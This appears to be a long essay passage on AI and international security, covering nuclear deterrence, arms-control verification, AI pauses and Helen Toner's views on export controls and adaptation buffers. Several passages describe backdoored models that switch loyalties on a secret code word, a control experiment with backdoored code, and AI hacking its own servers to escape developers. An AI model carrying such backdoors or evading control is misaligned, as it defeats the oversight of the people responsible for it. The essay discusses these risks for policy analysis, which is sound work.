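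Submarines are the hardest to find. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels far in water, but the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Navies also design their submarines to be so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and direct underwater drones. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through a loudspeaker.

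AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because this requires recognising patterns in more satellite images than analysts can look at. But cheap countermeasures such as netting, decoys and faster driving make the search harder again.

An attacker would also need to be nearly certain of destroying every submarine, since just one can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 per cent. Cyberattacks on command networks may be more promising than strikes on bunkers 700 metres underground, but nobody can test such an attack on the real target beforehand.

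These are good answers to Dafoe's worry about sensing, but they are less effective against Shulman's argument, in which an attacker need not find every submarine if it can shoot down the missiles they launch. At 10,000 interceptors per missile, a defence against 500 missiles would take five million interceptors. Winter-Levy points out that rivals can see construction on that scale and respond to it, but may not notice a state getting better at analysing intelligence it already collects.

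Whether they could respond in time depends on how fast the leader's industry grows. If it doubled once a year, a rival could add missiles and decoys. If it doubled every month, the rival's arsenal might be obsolete before its government settled on a plan, and fear of this might tempt the rival to attack first. The leader would face delays too. Winter-Levy expects testing the new systems and rewriting military doctrine to take much longer than the technical breakthrough.

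Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on a related disagreement over whether AI as capable as people would transform the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive power more widely. For the next few years, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case, because the obstacles they describe exist now and Shulman's scenario requires industrial growth that nobody has yet seen. Shulman himself said in 2024 that AI had not yet affected the great powers' ability to deter one another.

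### Racing and the case for early deals

States may race for such an advantage even if they doubt that it exists. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the pressure this creates. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and risk-taking wins, and its precautions determine the chance of avoiding disaster. In the model's Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

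That counts against the hope that openness alone will calm a race. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and Shulman wants openness as part of an agreement. He told Wiblin and Harris that each bloc would probably dislike being militarily helpless more than it would like having its rivals helpless. So while the winner is uncertain, a deal that rules out both outcomes can look better to everyone than the race. A state that is already far ahead, as the United States was in 1946 when it alone had the bomb, has less reason to sign.

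Shulman gives the Netherlands as an example of a state with something to bargain with, because it is home to ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could ask now for a treaty in which the United States promises not to use an AI lead to seize the oceans and space, or to interfere in other countries' elections. The Dutch would also need enough expertise of their own, and perhaps staff in American data centres, to check that the United States was keeping its promise.

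In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject arms control altogether. They start from a premise Shulman shares, that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. That premise makes verification crucial, because a state that honours an agreement could be left helpless if the agreement fails.

### Inspecting an AI's loyalties

The inspectors' main task would be to find out whose side an AI system would take in a crisis. A developer could train a model to behave well until it receives a secret code word and then switch loyalties. Shulman doubts that inspectors could reliably find such a backdoor in a finished model, noting that Russia and China cannot find every flaw in Microsoft Windows.

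Shulman suggests that rivals could instead build the code and training data together and check everything that goes in. He told 80,000 Hours that even this might fail, since people have slipped deliberate vulnerabilities into open-source software. As a last resort, the parties could share a simple recipe and each train its own copy. Each would then trust its own AI, but would also have a system that might help it build weapons of mass destruction.

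Nuclear inspection avoids most of these difficulties. Shulman's inspectors would have to judge a machine's motives, while the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would not have required its inspectors to judge motives at all. Inspectors with full access to a model's code and data might also be able to reproduce it, whereas measuring the fuel in a reactor does not give an inspector a bomb.

AI could help with the checking. Shulman hopes for AI advisers honest enough that two hostile governments would both accept their answers about a proposed deal. Once the technology is mature, each side could train its own adviser. But early on, the leader would not hand over its best model, because that model is the source of its bargaining power, and the other side could not build one as good.

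Shulman's proposed solution relies on the fact that checking an argument is often easier than finding one. The weaker side's AI would cross-examine the stronger side's AI under strict rules. The stronger AI would have to announce its hypotheses before an experiment, let cameras record the work and keep its answers consistent. With good enough rules, it could convince the weaker AI only by telling the truth.

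There is little evidence for this. Shulman cites an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which researchers had the model GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors and tested procedures for getting correct programs without backdoors. The procedures helped but were not perfect. The experiment also dealt with programs, which a checker can read in full, unlike a rival state's secret laboratories.

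Shulman mentions a nuclear ban only once, when discussing enforcement. He said that in a world with thousands of robots for every person, keeping AI out of the armed forces would be close to general disarmament. Like a ban on nuclear weapons, it would need a system that stopped any attempt to break it. The 1946 consultants asked for less, relying on a year's warning and the response of other states. With monthly doubling, that warning would be far too short, so Shulman's growth forecast would require a much stronger authority than theirs, but he does not describe one.

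### When a pause would do the most good

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Shulman did not sign it, though he supports a later statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He explained his view of pauses to 80,000 Hours with an argument about timing, and he does not use a nuclear comparison to explain it.

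Suppose AI has begun to automate AI research and is improving very fast. AI at that stage could be able to hack the servers it runs on, so having six months for safety work instead of two might let developers keep control of a system when they would otherwise lose it. An extra four months in 2023 would have achieved much less. Politicians would also find it easier to act at the later stage, when the evidence of danger was clearer.

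An early pause also has drawbacks. If only the worried companies stop, the least worried gain ground. A country that stops alone loses some of its lead, and a close race encourages everyone to cut corners. A pause on training also leaves rivals free to build chip factories and data centres. Campaigners have limited political capital, and Shulman would rather they used it to push for safety research and government supervision.

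Shulman's first choice is an international deal to control the pace of progress when AI is close to taking over AI research, a period that *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI* calls "crunch time". His second choice is a race between large blocs with a clear leader, whose lead would let it spend six or twelve months on safety rather than two. He thinks a close race between companies would be worst.

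If governments wait to pause AI development, they may act too late. Shulman himself told Wiblin and Harris that governments would struggle to respond once AI capabilities were doubling every few months or faster, and that a system for tracking chips takes years to set up. The gains from leading would also look largest at that point, giving governments the strongest reasons to refuse a deal or cheat on one. And they might not recognise the moment, just as most American intelligence and military planners did not foresee the first Soviet nuclear test.

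Shulman proposes preparing early but leaving a pause in AI development until late. He welcomed the 2023 American executive order that required developers to report on the training of powerful models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2026 are voluntary. Shulman gives no evidence that an early pause would use up the willingness to pause again. A short pause might have given governments practice in verifying a longer one.

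Shulman's case for waiting was reasonable in 2023, when AI did little AI research. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI helping with the research. By Shulman's reasoning, a binding international slowdown would therefore do more good now than it would have in 2023.

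## Helen Toner on why AI is unlike a nuclear weapon

Shulman compares AI with nuclear weapons to explain why states will want it, but Helen Toner doubts that AI is something a state either has or lacks. In 2019, shortly before her first interview with Wiblin and Harris, she testified to a commission that Congress had set up to examine the risks of dealing with China. Her main message was that officials should stop thinking of AI as something like a rocket or an aircraft, which a government can hope to keep inside its borders.

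### Counting, countering and containing

A nuclear weapon is a discrete object with few uses. An analyst can ask whether a country can build one and, if so, how many it has and of which types. AI, as Toner described it in 2019, is closer to a gradual improvement in software. It isn't useful to ask whether a country uses AI in its armed forces, because the improvement will appear in almost every system. Even the category of autonomous weapons lacks a clear boundary. Toner asked whether a land mine or an automated missile defence counts as one.

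Rivals can't count AI as they count weapons, because it has no unit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could limit each side to two missile-defence sites because both governments knew what a site was. No treaty could set a similar limit on slightly better logistics. A state can also design a defence against a particular weapon, but no single defence works against an opponent whose planning, intelligence and supply all improve a little each year.

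AI is also harder to contain for the same reason. Toner borrowed a test from Ryan Calo of the University of Washington: replace "AI" in a sentence with "advanced statistics" and see whether it still makes sense. Wiblin objected that governments have kept statistical methods secret, such as the wartime technique for estimating German tank production from serial numbers. Toner replied that the technique was more like a single AI model or dataset, which a government can protect, than like the whole field. Dafoe had stressed AI's greater economic value, which gives states a reason to refuse controls, whereas Toner's point is that states would struggle to define what they were controlling.

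### Electricity as the better comparison

Toner preferred to compare AI with electricity, another general-purpose technology. Armies gained few electric weapons, but electricity changed their communications, transport and supply. She thought it odd to ask who would get electricity first, since what mattered was who used it widely, and that required new infrastructure. She expected data storage to matter more to the Pentagon than drones would.

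Wiblin saw a problem with this for anyone working on AI policy. If AI is like the bomb, a few early decisions may matter enormously. But a group studying the security effects of electricity in the late nineteenth century might have changed very little, because everyone was going to get electricity soon anyway. Toner admitted that she had not thought about this as much as she would have liked, but suggested that such a group could have worked out what faster communication between commanders and their units would change. Her stronger example, later in the interview, was that generals might have avoided much of the suffering of the First World War if they had understood in advance what machine guns would do to men in trenches.

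Wiblin's objection applies to trying to decide who leads in AI, but not to preparing for particular uses of it. Toner's own model of successful preparation was nevertheless the research organisation RAND's work on nuclear deterrence in the early Cold War. RAND's strategists had the advantage of studying a discrete weapon whose effects they knew. Toner told the podcast host Nathan Labenz in 2025 that mutual assured destruction was clear because everyone understood what nuclear weapons did, whereas nobody knows what superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would look like or how much it would matter strategically.

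### Why Toner opposed locking research inside US borders

Toner thought the biggest flaw in her comparison of AI to electricity was that electricity had no equivalent of the AI research community. In 2019 that community published almost everything online, and companies gave away basic tools such as PyTorch. The US government could have restricted immigration or applied export controls, which treat a foreigner's work on a controlled technology in an American laboratory as an export.

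Such rules depend on researchers' cooperation. Rocket engineers accept secrecy because a rocket is nearly a missile, but Toner expected AI researchers to resist, since few of them would see their work as a key military advance. They had been outraged even when OpenAI chose, without a government order, to hold back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

Toner thought restrictions would drive the best researchers to Canada or Britain, or back home if they came from China or Russia. The United States had a lot to lose. According to figures she gave the commission, it had a net inflow of about 190,000 inventors, while China had a net outflow of about 50,000.

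### Could chip-making equipment play the part of uranium?

In 2025 Toner defended export controls on the machines that make advanced chips. This was consistent with her earlier position, because a machine is much easier to withhold than an idea. She told 80,000 Hours that she judges such controls by what the buyer will do instead. Refusing to sell a country light bulbs is pointless if it can buy them elsewhere. But ASML's most advanced lithography machines have no substitute, and American firms make most of the software for designing chips. Withholding the machines and software slows China's chip industry and keeps China dependent on American chips.

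She is less sure about controls on the chips themselves, partly because officials keep changing the reason for them. They first cited Chinese military use and human rights abuses, although a drone needs a much smaller chip than a data centre. Then the aim was to slow China's most advanced AI. David Sacks has since defined winning as having a larger share of the chip market. Some chips also get past the controls. According to Toner, the Chinese company Huawei used a front company to get a large stock of advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

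The case for treating equipment like uranium rests on how nonproliferation came to work. Vermeer (2024), a RAND researcher, explains in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that governments cannot recover a nuclear secret once it is out, and that other countries can rediscover it. Nonproliferation therefore focused on physical things that inspectors can monitor: fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems. Vermeer thinks the nuclear model will be of limited use for AI unless AI has something similarly physical to monitor.

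Lithography machines are a fair candidate for AI's equivalent of fissile material, because they are large, rare and made only by ASML. But every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whereas ASML's monopoly rests on an engineering lead that a rival might close. General Groves also relied on cornering a scarce input, uranium, and the Soviet Union still tested a bomb within four years. Anyone who obtains a leaked model can also copy it without a lithography machine.

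Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that states can match the best models within months. This is too strong for states trying to reach the frontier on their own, which need vast numbers of advanced chips, but it is right about everyone else. Chokepoints in the chip supply make the nuclear analogy hold for a few large states, and only until someone else can build the chipmaking machines.

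### Competition with China

Toner told 80,000 Hours that she was happy to say the United States was competing with China on AI, but not that the two were in a race. A race has a finish line, and coming second is worthless. Some people assume the finish line is AI that can improve itself, after which a small lead would keep growing, as in Shulman's account of how a lead could become military power. Toner thinks AI may instead keep getting better and spread through more and more uses, with no point at which one side wins. A government that wrongly believes there is a finish line will take risks that gain it nothing.

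The likelihood of theft also weakens the case for racing. Wiblin asked whether the United States was on track to stop China from stealing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of its best models. Toner said no. Her best hope was that China would see so little difference between secret models and freely available ones that it would not bother. A thief would still need computing power to run a stolen model widely or to build its successor, so an advantage in chips would keep some of its value. But "we have to get there first" is a poor reason to cut corners if the rival will soon have a copy. After Soviet spies stole bomb designs, their government still had to produce plutonium. An AI developer can also catch up without theft by training its model on a stronger model's answers, as OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing in January 2025.

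Toner was also pessimistic about diplomacy. In September 2025 she said the American and Chinese governments were "barely talking at all". China had suspended talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and it used its willingness to talk as a bargaining chip. At official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who specialised in the United States and knew almost nothing about AI.

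American diplomats also remembered 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that China would stop stealing trade secrets from American companies. According to Toner, the consensus is that China resumed within months. If so, outsiders could tell that China was breaking the agreement, and the problem was enforcement more than verification, though an AI treaty would need to solve both.

Toner gives an American account of the relationship with China. But she told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that Cold War analogies fit China poorly, because the Soviet Union wanted to spread its ideology across the world, whereas the Chinese Communist Party cares most about stability and control at home.

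### Military AI and nuclear command

Toner thinks the public pays too much attention to killer drones. She and colleagues at CSET have studied decision support systems, which help commanders interpret information and choose what to do. The researchers advise officers to check what a system was built for, whether its training data match the battlefield, and whether its operators understand its limits. Toner told Labenz about company demonstrations in which an officer asks for three "non-escalatory" courses of action, and wondered how a language model could identify what is escalatory.

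Toner expects the armed forces to adopt AI slowly, because their rules for buying and testing equipment do not suit software. But acting faster than the enemy is a huge advantage in battle, so commanders have a strong reason to hand decisions over to AI.

Toner came closest to discussing AI in nuclear command in 2019, when Wiblin mentioned that American nuclear systems had until recently used floppy disks. She was horrified but accepted his reply that there is a case for leaving a proven system alone. She did not discuss AI in nuclear command in her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

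### Adaptation buffers instead of nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed nonproliferation for AI that could help terrorists, with controls on chips, model weights and what models will do for users. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts the danger but thinks an indefinite ban on access would be oppressive and ineffective.

Toner's argument depends on the cost of training the best model rising each year while the cost of matching an existing model falls sharply. At the rate Dafoe gave, a tenfold fall every two years, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million to match in four years. A government can therefore watch the frontier by looking for the largest computing clusters, but to block a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, it has to watch more and more people using less and less equipment.

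Toner asks readers to imagine that, over time, building a bomb took less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The nuclear regime has avoided this problem because bomb-making never improved in that way.

Her alternative is to use what she calls an "adaptation buffer", the period between when experts can forecast a specific dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. During this period, governments and companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, speed up vaccine production and help power and water companies improve their security. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of their newest models, and better testing can start it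 earlier. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already urged governments to reduce the harm from AI that has spread, alongside efforts to limit its spread.

Wiblin's main objection was that there may be no good defence against some engineered pandemics, so preventing access would be the only option. Toner answered that the models will spread anyway. Their spread is a reason to prepare, but it does not guarantee that preparation will work. She concedes that the buffer might be too short, and that her argument does not cover AI that escapes human control.

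Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The evidence since then is mixed. Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory and found that AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of those tasks. But Anthropic had released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Vaccine factories take far longer to build, so the buffer is long enough only if governments act on early forecasts.

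Toner credits nuclear nonproliferation with success. She told 80,000 Hours that the world arguably "muddled through" with nuclear weapons, but that doing so took a massive treaty and a huge monitoring system. She also thinks the safety rules that followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station were so onerous that they all but killed the American nuclear industry, and that AI developers should therefore want sensible rules before they have an accident of their own.

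### The 2019 argument in 2026

Toner was right that AI would spread through many kinds of work, but much of that AI now comes from a few very capable systems. In 2019 Wiblin asked her about systems that would learn language and general reasoning and then take on many different tasks. Toner said she read about them at weekends, but they were not part of CSET's work. Large language models now fit that description fairly well, so an intelligence agency can usefully ask which companies have trained a leading one, and in which countries. The count would be rough, because models differ by degree, but it would be more useful than it was in 2019. Toner made this kind of comparison in 2025, when she told 80,000 Hours that China was probably six to twelve months behind.

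Toner expected hacking to be the first area of security that AI would affect, because a system can practise against simulated networks and get quick feedback. Her prediction has held up well. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to do most of the work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations.

The openness Toner described has shrunk. In her essay on nonproliferation, she described a status quo in which companies keep new frontier models private, and equivalents that anyone can download follow months or years later. Many researchers have evidently accepted secrecy from an employer, but Toner's warning was about restrictions that a government imposes without their support, so it remains largely untested. The United States has meanwhile put its lead in talent at risk by deterring skilled immigrants, which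 Toner ranked in 2025 among the most damaging things the Trump administration had done to American competitiveness.

In 2020 China added several AI technologies, including personalised recommendation, to its list of restricted exports. A reader of Toner's 2019 account would not have expected a government to pick out particular AI technologies in this way. Yet Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also publish capable models for anyone to download. Toner told Labenz that openness makes sense for a follower that wants to show how good it is and attract talent, but that a leader faces a harder choice.

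Vermeer's comparison of four technologies helps to sort out which kinds of AI the nuclear precedent fits.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

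The entries for genetic engineering describe the 1970s, when scientists paused some experiments until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. Vermeer suggests governing AI like nuclear technology if it is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, he points to genetic engineering. He warns against following the example of encryption, where American export controls failed to stop software from spreading.

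An AI system can move between these categories. A new frontier model needs a huge cluster of chips, so it starts out close to the nuclear case. Once others can match it cheaply or download it, controlling it is much more like controlling encryption. Export controls on chip-making equipment can delay that change, and Toner's adaptation buffer is the time that remains before it happens.
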